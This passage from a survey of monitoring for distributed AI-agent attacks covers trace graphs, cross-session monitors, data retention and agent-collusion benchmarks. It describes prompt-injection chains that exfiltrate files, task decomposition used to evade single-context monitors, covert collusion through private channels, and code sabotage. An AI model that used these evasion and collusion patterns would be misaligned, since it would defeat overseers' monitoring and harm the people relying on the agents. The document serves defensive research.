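The method suits incomplete logs better than earlier methods do, because it works from observed facts, such as a folder having become readable, even when nobody recorded the action responsible. Shvo and colleagues turn the problem into a planning task for one agent, with extra conditions that track which agent can use which object. The planner may discard an observation it cannot explain, but this adds a large time penalty. Every action in the plan also adds a small penalty, because some actions may have gone unobserved. The best explanation therefore discards few observations and assumes few unseen steps.

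Shvo and colleagues assume that all the agents share complete knowledge of the situation, but agents in a decomposed attack usually don't. The assumption is more reasonable when one person directs all the agents and the monitor is trying to infer that person's plan.

### How long two plans can look the same

Plan recognition treats the environment as fixed. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how to change the environment so that agents reveal their goals sooner. Their measure, *worst-case distinctiveness*, is the largest number of steps an agent can take while its actions still fit a shortest plan for each of at least two goals. Despite the name, a lower number is better for the observer.

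In their example, passengers enter an airport and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. A passenger can take four steps forward before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. One well-placed barrier makes the two groups separate at the first step, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0 without making either route longer.

To calculate worst-case distinctiveness for two goals, a planner finds plans for two imaginary agents, one for each goal. It counts each step they take together as slightly less than a full step. The reduction is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so both agents still follow shortest plans but separate as late as they can. The number of steps they share is the worst-case distinctiveness. For more than two goals, the method compares every pair and takes the largest result.

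The measure is 2 for the theft and the audit, because both begin with opening the folder and copying the records. The firm could reduce it by creating an audit role that opens the folder only for reports addressed to its registered auditor, and by requiring a manager to approve any other access. An audit would then begin with the audit role and a theft with a request to the manager, so the measure would fall to 0. The audit would still take three steps, while the theft would now take four. Other legitimate work may also need the manager's approval, so a request would rule out the audit but would not prove theft.

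Keren and colleagues would not allow this change, because they require the shortest plan for every goal to stay the same length. That requirement makes sense for airport passengers, but a firm has no reason to preserve a thief's shortest route. Under their stricter rule, an automatic search for actions to remove reduced the measure in only 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the type. When it did, the average reduction was about 3.4 steps in three types of problem and one step in the fourth.

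The guarantee also depends on agents taking the shortest route. A thief could use the audit role as a decoy and approach the manager later. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* extends the measure to agents that take longer routes, whether deliberately or naively.

The original method also assumes that the observer sees every action. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* instead counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal, and reduces that number by choosing where to place sensors. In the redesigned firm, a monitor without records of permission requests and changes would miss the only early difference between the plans and could not tell them apart until the email. Logging both would bring that number back to 0.

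### Graphs built from agents' traces

Researchers have begun to build graphs like these for language-model agents. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent's trace as a program and analyses it before each tool call. Its registry lists what each tool reads and changes, including effects that do not appear in the trace. For example, a command that downloads a code repository also creates a folder on the agent's computer.

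The registry doesn't show why an agent chose an action, so a language model reads the earlier messages and tool results and judges which of them led to each choice. If a user asks an agent to send a reminder, the agent's choice of the email tool depends on that request, while the recipient's address may depend on an earlier tool result. Each item in the graph also has a confidentiality level and an *integrity* level, meaning how far the agent can trust it. When several items feed into a new one, the new item takes their highest confidentiality and lowest integrity. AgentArmor stops the agent if confidential data would flow somewhere less protected, or if untrusted text would control an action that requires trusted input.

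In the three-agent firm, the copied file would inherit the folder's high confidentiality, so the system would stop the email to an outside address. It would also stop the auditor's email unless the firm added an exception. AgentArmor supports rules of this kind, such as one that lets an agent send a file's contents only to members of a privileged group.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo's planted instructions and compared it with other defences:

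| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent, which writes permissions for each task | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL, which applies data-flow rules to generated code | 0% | 48% |

CaMeL's strict rules stopped every attack, but the agents completed about a third fewer harmless tasks than they did without a defence. AgentArmor avoided most of that loss by relying on a language model's judgement of which items depend on one another. Building the graphs, which requires this judgement, took 70% of its running time of about 21 seconds, while checking the rules took about one second.

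A separate test covered nine types of planted instruction. With GPT-4o, AgentArmor caught 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless cases. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, it caught 85% and wrongly flagged 8%. Both models are far behind current ones. Even with GPT-4o's rates, only about 4% of flagged cases would be attacks if one case in 1,000 were an attack.

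Recall was only 40% when the planted text was a direct command. In many of these cases the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the harmful instruction seemed to have the user's authority. When Wang and colleagues tried forbidding agents to take instructions from files, they caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate tasks, because users often want an agent to follow a document. The access agent, as a confused deputy, faces a similar problem with requests from other agents.

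All these tests used single agents, so they do not measure how well AgentArmor recognises a plan split across several agents. A graph of the mailing agent's trace alone would begin with a file in the workspace. Unless the workspace had kept the file's confidentiality level, nothing in that graph would lead the system to stop the email.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds one graph for a whole group of agents, with agents and tools as nodes and messages and tool calls as links. The graph starts with the interactions that the design allows, and the system adds what happens during a run. Language models check individual nodes and links for planted instructions and misused tools. The system also compares longer routes through the graph with a library of attack paths, which a language model proposes and security experts revise.

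He and colleagues demonstrated SentinelAgent on two groups of agents. The first was an email assistant, in which an incoming message led the agents to forward a malicious link. The attack took the same route through the graph as an ordinary automatic reply, so the monitor also had to examine the messages and tool inputs. The second was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. One agent read a file containing an instruction to run a program, the orchestrator passed the instruction on, and another agent ran the program, which uploaded a private file to an outside server. SentinelAgent traced the whole chain. This is a more relevant test of preparation across agents than AgentDojo, but He and colleagues report no recall or false-positive rate for either system.

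When a route matches a known attack path, SentinelAgent repeats its checks on each node and link with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing abnormal, it refers the case to security staff. This is reasonable for plans like the audit and the theft, which follow the same route and differ in whether someone authorised them. He et al. considered treating every unexpected route as a potential attack, but concluded that this would cause too many false positives. The library of known attack paths can therefore miss an attack that neither the language model nor the experts anticipated.

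### Missing conditions and spurious links

A monitor that matches effects to needs can find a link only if its lists include both the effect and the need. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, few people would have listed message exchange between agents as an effect of access to a shared software repository. Writing complete lists is slow and error-prone, and a tool's documentation may not mention every effect. An action that succeeds when its listed requirements seem unmet can reveal a gap in either the log or the list, but finding out which takes further evidence.

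Some steps take effect only through language. A message saying that the auditor has approval may persuade the access agent to open the folder, although the message changes no file or permission. The empty file in the AI Village case convinced other agents that a contact list was real, but a tool registry would have recorded only that an agent had created a file. A language model can interpret such effects, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit its mistakes. Agents can also reword the information they pass on, and Hu and Wang's data-flow monitor did no better than chance once the visible links were gone.

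A graph can also link nearly everything. A language model reads its whole context before each action, so in principle every action depends on everything the agent has read. Under AgentArmor's rule for combining items, a single untrusted web page would then make every later action untrusted. To avoid this, a monitor has to leave out most possible links, and it will make mistakes. A trace of 100 actions contains 4,950 pairs. If most pairs are unrelated and the monitor wrongly links 1% of those, the graph will contain about 50 false links.

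Some false links arise because an earlier step only appears to enable a later one. Suppose the access agent gives the reporting agent access to the customer folder on Monday, and the reporting agent copies the records on Wednesday. The monitor links the steps because the copying requires access. But if the reporting agent already had access through another role, it could have copied the records anyway. The monitor should therefore check whether the later step would have been possible without the earlier one. If two separate permissions each allow the copying, it remains possible when either one is removed, so the monitor also has to test removing both.

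Recording exact files and folders reduces the number of coincidental matches. A firm with 50 folder openings and 40 outside attachments a day has 2,000 possible pairs, but only a few of the attachments may contain data from a newly opened folder. A monitor can find these attachments by comparing their contents with the files in the folder, although an exact comparison will fail if an agent has summarised or reformatted the records first.

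## Linking activity across sessions and accounts

When a thief spreads the three-agent firm's theft over several sessions and accounts, a monitor has to find those few sessions among all the harmless ones from the same period before it can connect the steps.

Comparing every session with every other is too slow. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n sessions, so a million sessions make about 500 billion pairs. Even if only one pair in 100 million looked related by chance, a reviewer would have 5,000 false matches to check. Monitors therefore group sessions by sender or topic before comparing them.

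### Sorting by user

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) groups sessions by user. Experts list the components that each type of attack needs. For phishing, these might be a login form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. A language model reads the agent's outputs in each session and marks the components the user obtained. The monitor combines these marks into one list per user and flags a user whose list covers a set fraction of the components for any attack. The model reads each session once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of sessions.

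The monitor ignores the user's stated purpose. Isak and Dressman argue that an attacker can easily invent an innocent purpose but still has to obtain the components.

They also measured how much separate sessions help an attacker. They gave nine models the same divided tasks in three ways and counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the components. The success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came in successive turns, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session.

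On 336 test cases, Magnet's recall was 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third monitor selected the 20 most suspicious messages from the user's whole history and judged them together. Its recall was 72.0%, so most of the improvement came from reading across sessions rather than from Magnet's running list. The list helped more when the history contained many copies of one session. With 25 copies, the 20-message monitor's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies displaced other evidence, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

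Magnet's precision was about 95% on a test set with a far higher share of attacks than ordinary traffic. If half the test cases were attacks, its false-positive rate was about 3.6%. At that rate, if one user in 1,000 were an attacker, only about 2% of flagged users would be attackers. A list that only grows may also count against long-standing customers. A web developer could build login forms, write email templates and set up hosting in a single month.

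If a thief split their activity between two accounts, each account's list would show only part of it. Isak and Dressman leave this problem open, but suggest linking accounts through evidence that is harder to spread across them, such as payment details or device fingerprints.

### Grouping requests as they arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, by Brown and colleagues, describes a monitor that groups requests by subject, so it does not need to know who sent them. The monitor is *online* because it checks requests as they arrive and can refuse them, and *stateful* because it remembers earlier ones.

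In the test attack, a supervising model divides a hard cybersecurity task among workers, giving each one limited context and a subtask that resembles ordinary software work. The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard tasks alone. With GPT-5.2 as the workers, it solved about 37%, so the workers supplied skill that the supervisor lacked. A standard monitor, which reads one context at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

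The stateful monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. It scores how suspicious the request is.
2. An *embedding* model converts the request into a list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. The monitor compares these numbers with the centre of each existing group of requests, and assigns the request to the closest match.
4. Each group keeps its most suspicious entries, with their scores, session identifiers and excerpts of the text.
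5. If the request's own score is high, or its group has accumulated enough suspicious evidence, a second monitor reads the group's top entries and decides whether to allow the request.

Like the sequential tests, this adds up weak evidence, but over many sessions instead of one trace. The second monitor is a language model instructed to treat related suspicious steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one. It is also told not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities, though Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their policy is strict enough to block some legitimate defensive work.

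Showing the second monitor a short selection saves time and may also improve detection. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model every incoming message from every session in chronological order. Its recall fell by about half on a harder set of cases, where individual sessions were worded more innocently, even though the text fitted easily within the model's context limit. When the same model read only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, its recall held up on both sets. Each set had just 54 scenarios, and all the tests used one family of models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

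### Routing cost and delay

With M groups, the monitor makes M comparisons for each request. For 10,000 groups and a million requests, that is 10 billion comparisons, a fiftieth of the number needed to compare every pair of requests. Each comparison is simple arithmetic on two lists of numbers. Comparing all the groups with one another would take about 50 million comparisons per request. Brown and colleagues' measurements matched the pattern of M comparisons per request, and the monitor's memory use also grew in proportion to the number of groups.

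The second monitor is much slower, but few requests reach it, so the added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic. The delays probably mostly affect people whose work resembles an attack, such as security staff.

### How many campaigns it caught, and how soon

Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with simulated data-centre traffic. They measured recall per *campaign*, meaning all the sessions and accounts that serve one harmful objective, but counted false positives per conversation.

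| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, set to flag more | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, set to flag more | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Campaign recall can be high even when a monitor misses most harmful conversations. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of catching each one, and its errors were independent, it would still flag at least one conversation in 65% of campaigns with ten harmful conversations. Much of the harm could be done before the first flag, so time to detection also matters.

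Brown and colleagues measured detection time in harmful steps. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for the standard one, a reduction of about 32%. The stateful monitor also caught 85.0% of campaigns at these settings, compared with 68.3% for the standard one. The 99th percentile describes the slowest detections, so the stateful monitor would usually have flagged a campaign sooner. But a plan as short as the three-step theft could be over before its group had accumulated much evidence.

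The stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. When harmless traffic outnumbered harmful traffic ten to one, the monitor caught 87.2% of campaigns and flagged 3.09% of harmless conversations. At a hundred to one, it caught slightly fewer campaigns and flagged 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor evaluates each context separately, so extra traffic should not affect its trade-off between recall and false positives.

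A likely reason is that the groups fill with harmless requests that look suspicious. Suppose 1% of the harmless requests on some subject receive high suspicion scores. A group with 1,000 harmless requests then contains 10 high-scoring ones, and a group with 10,000 contains 100. The campaign adds the same few requests to either group, so in the larger group they are less likely to stand out or to be among those the second monitor reads.

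### When misuse is rarer

The hundred-to-one test had 27,200 harmless conversations and therefore about 272 harmful ones. The monitor's false-positive rate of 1.47% means it wrongly refused about 400 of the harmless conversations. Even if it had also refused every harmful one, about 60% of its refusals would have been mistakes.

Misuse is likely to be much rarer than this in ordinary traffic. The next table assumes a million harmless conversations, the same false-positive rate, and a monitor that catches every harmful conversation:

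| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Harmful conversations | Wrong refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 14,700 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 14,700 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 14,700 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 14,700 | 0.07% |

If there are 10,000 benign cases for every harmful one, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.01% or lower for half of the refusals to be correct. A threshold strict enough to achieve that rate would also reduce recall.

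A provider could instead filter the traffic first. If a filter for cybersecurity requests kept every harmful conversation and 1% of the harmless ones, it would cut the ratio of harmless to harmful conversations from 10,000:1 to 100:1. But most of the remaining harmless conversations would be legitimate security work, which is the hardest kind to distinguish from an attack.

### Two months of deliberate attacks

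Six testers spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs, and could see the monitor's scores and group assignments.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. First, the monitor sometimes divided related activity between neighbouring groups, so no group had enough evidence and the review came late. They changed the monitor to match each request with several related groups instead of one. Second, ambiguous entries stayed in a group's memory too long and caused false alarms about later requests. The revised monitor removes duplicates and ranks the remaining entries by suspicion before it passes any to the second monitor. Removing duplicates should also reduce the crowding that Isak and Dressman found in their 20-message monitor.

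The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards within one session. Attackers who fail often try a variant in a new session, sometimes under another user ID, and the monitor groups these variants together. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

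This benefit may be smaller outside the test, because an attacker who succeeds at the first attempt leaves fewer related traces than six people working repeatedly on a fixed set of tasks. Brown and colleagues also accept that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) had similarly concluded that decomposition could often still defeat an earlier stateful monitor.

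### Similar requests and complementary ones

Grouping by subject finds similar requests, but the steps of a plan may have little in common. Opening a folder, compiling a file and sending an email are different subjects, and only the customer's name or the file might connect them. The workers in Brown and colleagues' attack all examined the same target, so the embedding had more to match. Magnet can combine unlike components, but only within one user's list.

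Harmless users also act in groups. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) studied campaigns that collect a model's answers through many accounts to train a rival model, a practice called *distillation*. Khilar concludes that a monitor with only the text of the queries, and no payment or network data, can pick out such a campaign only when no group of ordinary users looks equally distinctive that week.

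On 17 weeks of real chatbot traffic that Khilar had not used for development, the monitors caught simple campaigns of 50 accounts in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But those accounts made up 14 to 50% of the accounts in each test. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector had both useful recall and an acceptable false-alarm rate. In the development data, a harmless team testing a model from several accounts set off the alarm about as often as distillation did.

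Other evidence about accounts can fill some of this gap. When Khilar told the monitor which accounts made up 30% of a campaign, it recovered 96 to 100% of all the campaign's accounts from their queries. This result is optimistic because Khilar also gave the monitor the size of the campaign and set the thresholds using the test data. Still, it suggests a practical way to divide the work, with payment or network records used to identify a few accounts and the content of their requests used to find the rest.

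Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. Many of the prompts could have come from an ordinary data analyst, but coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure. In one campaign, the accounts also shared payment methods and had synchronised timing.

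### Looking back over stored conversations

An online monitor has to group each request as it arrives, while an offline system can collect a large sample and sort it all at once. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an offline system that Anthropic uses. A language model summarises each conversation, an embedding model turns the summaries into numbers, and a standard algorithm uses those numbers to group similar conversations. Another model call then gives each group a title and a description, so analysts can look for suspicious groups without reading every conversation. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

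Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Clio's advantage over Magnet's expert lists is that nobody had to list this kind of abuse in advance.

Clio is much less suited to finding small campaigns. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They treat its groups of conversations as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a group alone.

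In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe a complementary system, also at Anthropic, that usually follows one user at a time. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, which the model uses to write a report on the user's overall activity. One request to click a button could be part of a software test, while thousands of them could reveal a scheme to defraud advertisers. The report cites specific interactions so that a human reviewer can check its conclusions.

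Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether there was harm. Those figures don't measure how often the final reports detect a distributed plan. A summary may leave out a detail that seems unimportant by itself, such as a file name, even if that detail is the only link to another session. Isak and Dressman make the same objection to compressing a user's history before anyone knows which parts will matter.

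Offline analysis also comes too late for a provider to refuse the step that completes a plan, unless the plan is slow. The provider can still use the results to ban the accounts and decide what an online monitor should look for next.

### Privacy and retention

All these methods require a provider to keep some information from earlier sessions. When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it protects privacy by discarding groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. That rule could discard a campaign of ten short sessions. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore switches off the minimum size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

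Many business customers had *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and responses after processing them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. If a campaign leaves more than a month between steps, the records of one step could still be deleted before the next.

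Customers in regulated industries objected to the change. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. During the transition, eligible customers can have zero retention for some of these models, so Anthropic has no stored conversations to compare in those cases.

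OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* states that the company's existing safety checks for customers with zero data retention judge each interaction separately. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system intended to find patterns across related interactions without giving its staff access to the content. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

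Both arrangements limit who can read customers' data, but they may also limit which sessions a monitor can compare. If an attacker uses stolen logins from two companies, a system that examines each company's records separately will analyze only part of the campaign at a time. A provider could also delete the conversations and keep only Magnet's marks for longer. The marks reveal far less than the text, but without the text a reviewer could not check whether a mark was correct.

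### Plans divided between providers

A provider that retains data for longer still cannot see the part of a plan that runs on another company's systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of more than 20 deceptive dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a different provider's model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model produced pictures. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed how the business deceived its users or made money from them. Anthropic shared its findings with the other providers after its investigation.

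Brown and colleagues' attack poses the same difficulty. Its supervisor can run on the attacker's own computer because its model, gpt-oss-120b, is freely downloadable. No provider can then see the supervisor's trace, which would contain every subtask, and the company that hosts the workers sees only the separate subtasks they receive.

Providers can exchange IP addresses, payment details and other signs of a campaign without pooling their customers' conversations. Anthropic says partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped it identify some of the distillation campaigns. Sharing these signs works when an attacker reuses infrastructure, but a careful attacker could use separate accounts and connections for each provider.

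A firm that runs its own agents is in a better position because it could record every tool call in its own systems and merge the traces, even if the access, reporting and mailing agents used models from three companies.

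## Comparing what agents say with what they do

A firm that has merged its agents' traces can compare what the agents told one another with what they did and what resulted. Messages are often the best evidence of purpose, because agents that plan together usually have to discuss the plan. Actions show how much of the plan they carried out. Outcomes show whether anyone was harmed, but the same outcome can have several causes.

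Evidence from agents' messages often conflicts with evidence from their actions. Agents may agree on a plan and then act in ways that do not serve it. They may also cause harm without exchanging a message, because each responds to the same public information. In the three-agent firm, even an openly criminal message would not cause a leak if the mailing agent never sent the file.

### Collusion as a loss to the group

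Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion by what it costs the whole group. They give several agents a joint task with a known objective, such as matching software jobs to the agents best suited to them. A *coalition* is a group of two or more agents that coordinate, and it colludes if its choices reduce the joint reward. Let F be the joint reward, x\* the choices all the agents make when nobody colludes, c the coalition's choices, and o the choices of the others. The coalition is *Δ-collusive* if

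F(x\*) − F(c, o) ≥ Δ,

where Δ is greater than zero. Two incompetent agents could cause the same loss, so an auditor also needs evidence that the agents coordinated.

Suppose agents A, B and C each choose one of three jobs, or none. They earn the rewards below, except that two agents who choose the same job both earn nothing.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 8 |
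| C | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The joint reward is highest, at 22, when A takes job 1, B takes job 2 and C takes job 3. But A and B can raise their combined reward from 12 to 16 by agreeing to take jobs 2 and 3. C is then left with job 1, and the joint reward falls to 19.

To see who benefits, Nakamura and colleagues also calculate each agent's *regret*, the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice:

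regretᵢ = maxₐ rᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − rᵢ(x).

Here rᵢ(x) is agent i's actual reward, and rᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) is the reward it would have received if it had chosen a and the others had kept their choices. The *coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the coalition's average regret.

| What happens | Joint reward | Loss | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B take jobs 2 and 3, C takes job 1 | 19 | 3 | 0 |
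| A and B also convince C that job 1 is taken, so C does nothing | 16 | 6 | 3 |

The advantage is zero in the second row, although A and B gained 4 and C lost 7, because C could not do better by changing its own choice once the other two jobs were gone. The measure can therefore miss a coalition that simply takes the best options. It detects the false claim in the third row because C passed up a job it could have had.

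An auditor who measures only the loss in overall performance can also miss collusion. In a simulated hospital, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions of agents to benefit themselves without lowering the hospital's overall performance. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage, while the hospital did about as well as it did without collusion.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

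The main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being asked. In the control runs, all the agents talked on one public channel. Nakamura and colleagues then added a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without hinting that they should collude. In a third set of runs, the researchers told the pair to maximise its combined reward.

A language model, GPT-5.4, read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The table shows how many of the 19 models scored higher than in the control runs:

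| Change from the control runs | Private channel only | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 | 15 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 | 15 |

The first column does not establish hidden collusion, in which agents gain an unfair advantage while their messages seem innocent, although Nakamura and colleagues initially read it that way. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would still rise about a third of the time. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not establish any change in the agents' actions.

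The messages did change, with the judge's score rising by an average of 0.51 points (confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). In their statistical appendix, Nakamura and colleagues therefore describe the unprompted behaviour mainly as attempted collusion.

Even that description may be too strong. On one of the judge's three scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and the average increase was only half a point. In one example from the private channel, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner choose another to avoid duplication, as a cooperative agent should. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of secrecy.

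The best evidence of unprompted collusion in actions comes from one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Over 50 paired runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30), while the judge's score rose by only 0.13. However, Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the longer test because it had already shown a large increase, which makes a chance result more likely.

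Three people also rated 36 of the transcripts. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, though a sample this small could hide a substantial difference. The raters agreed more about whether collusion had occurred than about whether agents had tried to deceive or manipulate others. GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model, gave lower scores when used as the judge.

Among the 19 models, those with larger rises in the judge's score did not tend to have larger rises in coalition advantage. The correlation was −0.24 when agents were not prompted to collude and −0.14 when they were, and neither differs reliably from zero. A developer could not have used the judge's scores to predict which models' agents would gain most from colluding.

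### Plans that agents do not carry out

Some agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that did not help the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues call this *collusion on paper* and saw it in groups of six Kimi K2 Instruct agents, where two agents in each group were told to collude. This was apparently a failure to coordinate rather than a result of other agents taking the best jobs first. Better options were still available when the colluders chose, and letting them choose first made no significant difference.

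A monitor that reads messages would flag these agents, but one that measures outcomes would not. Both would be right about what they measure. The flag's usefulness depends on the firm's aim, as it does with agents that refuse. A flag on a failed plan could still matter if the agents are likely to try again with a more capable model.

False beliefs can also spread without much effect on the result. In a meeting-scheduling test, colluding agents repeated a false claim that one participant was away all week. As the number of colluders grew, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion, but the quality of the schedule often changed much less. A monitor that checks only the final schedule could therefore miss a successful deception that might do harm in a later task.

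Reading the private messages helped when the agents were colluding. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4 mini, a monitor read the private channel and posted any coordination it found on the public one, and the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. But the monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who would take which job, even a harmless one. Because the agents in all these pairs were told to collude, the test does not show how much useful cooperation such a monitor would disrupt.

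All of these measurements require the auditor to know who belongs to the coalition. A group of six agents has 57 possible coalitions of two or more. An auditor who calculated the advantage of each and reported the largest would often find an apparent coalition by chance.

### Sabotage that remains visible in the code

The agents in Nakamura and colleagues' job tests choose from a short list of actions, so their choices reveal little about their reasons. Programming agents leave much more evidence. Radev, Haas and colleagues' *The Best-Laid SCHEMEs* introduces SCHEME, a benchmark built from eight open-source software libraries. Each of its 17 tasks pairs ordinary programming work with a hidden act of sabotage. The sabotage requires every agent, so success shows that they coordinated.

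Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro completed both the ordinary work and the sabotage in 84% of runs, compared with 46% for GPT-5.1 Codex. The two models had similar numbers of communication failures per run. Gemini did better because it recovered from about 73% of them, compared with about 56% for Codex.

The sabotage was nevertheless easy to detect. A monitor that could not read the agents' messages to one another flagged 100% of Gemini's attempts and 81% of Codex's, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

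These results are compatible with the failures of monitors that read one step at a time. In Hu and Wang's experiments, such monitors failed because each fragment looked like ordinary text. Radev and colleagues' agents could divide the planning, but their code still had to carry out the sabotage, and the monitor could read the code. By the limit R − F ≤ ε, a recall of 81% with 2% false positives is possible only if sabotaged and harmless work differ by at least 0.79 in what the monitor sees. The edits therefore contained strong evidence, and the monitor did not need to know which agent had told another to make them.

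Prompting the agents to avoid detection did not help them much, as undetected sabotage stayed between 0% and 2.4% of runs. When Radev and colleagues told the agents that a monitor was present, Gemini's success rate halved and no more of its sabotage escaped detection than before.

A false-positive rate of 2% is still high for routine use, because most flags would be false if sabotage were rare. The result also depends on the harm being present in the product. In the three-agent firm, a monitor that inspected only the finished file could not distinguish the theft from the audit.

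### High prices without an agreement

A price gives an investigator far less evidence than a piece of software does. When the agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment had a private channel, one told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. Without the channel, an investigator would have only their matching prices as evidence.

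Matching prices do not prove collusion. The agents all had the same wholesale costs, so strong competition could also have driven them to the same price. Agents that run the same model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code the same name. Anthropic says such similarity can make competition disappear, but does not report how far above the competitive level the agents' prices were.

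Economists use that level as a baseline, because competing firms have no joint objective of the kind Nakamura and colleagues give their agents. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, use a standard index:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If each firm would earn a profit of 20 under competition and 30 under monopoly, an observed profit of 27 gives an index of 0.7.

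A high index does not show how the agents keep prices up. In a cartel, a firm that undercuts the others expects them to cut their own prices until cheating no longer pays. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for this threat in four steps:

1. Copy a running market, including every agent's history and the random numbers that will affect its later choices.
2. In the copy, force one agent to cut its price for one round, for example from 1.81 to 1.63.
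3. Compare its rival's next price in the copy with the rival's next price in the original market.
4. Check whether the response is larger than an ordinary competitor's, and whether the cut still paid.

The third step needs a baseline because even a firm that only maximises its current profit will follow a rival's price cut by 29% to 44%.

Tran and Yu trained small pricing agents against different opponents. One set learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price. Another learned to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting. When agents from each set later played against copies of themselves, the main example from each had a profit index of 0.96. But the first set did not respond to a forced price cut, while the second matched it in full. Only the second set could enforce a cartel, and only in four of nine training runs.

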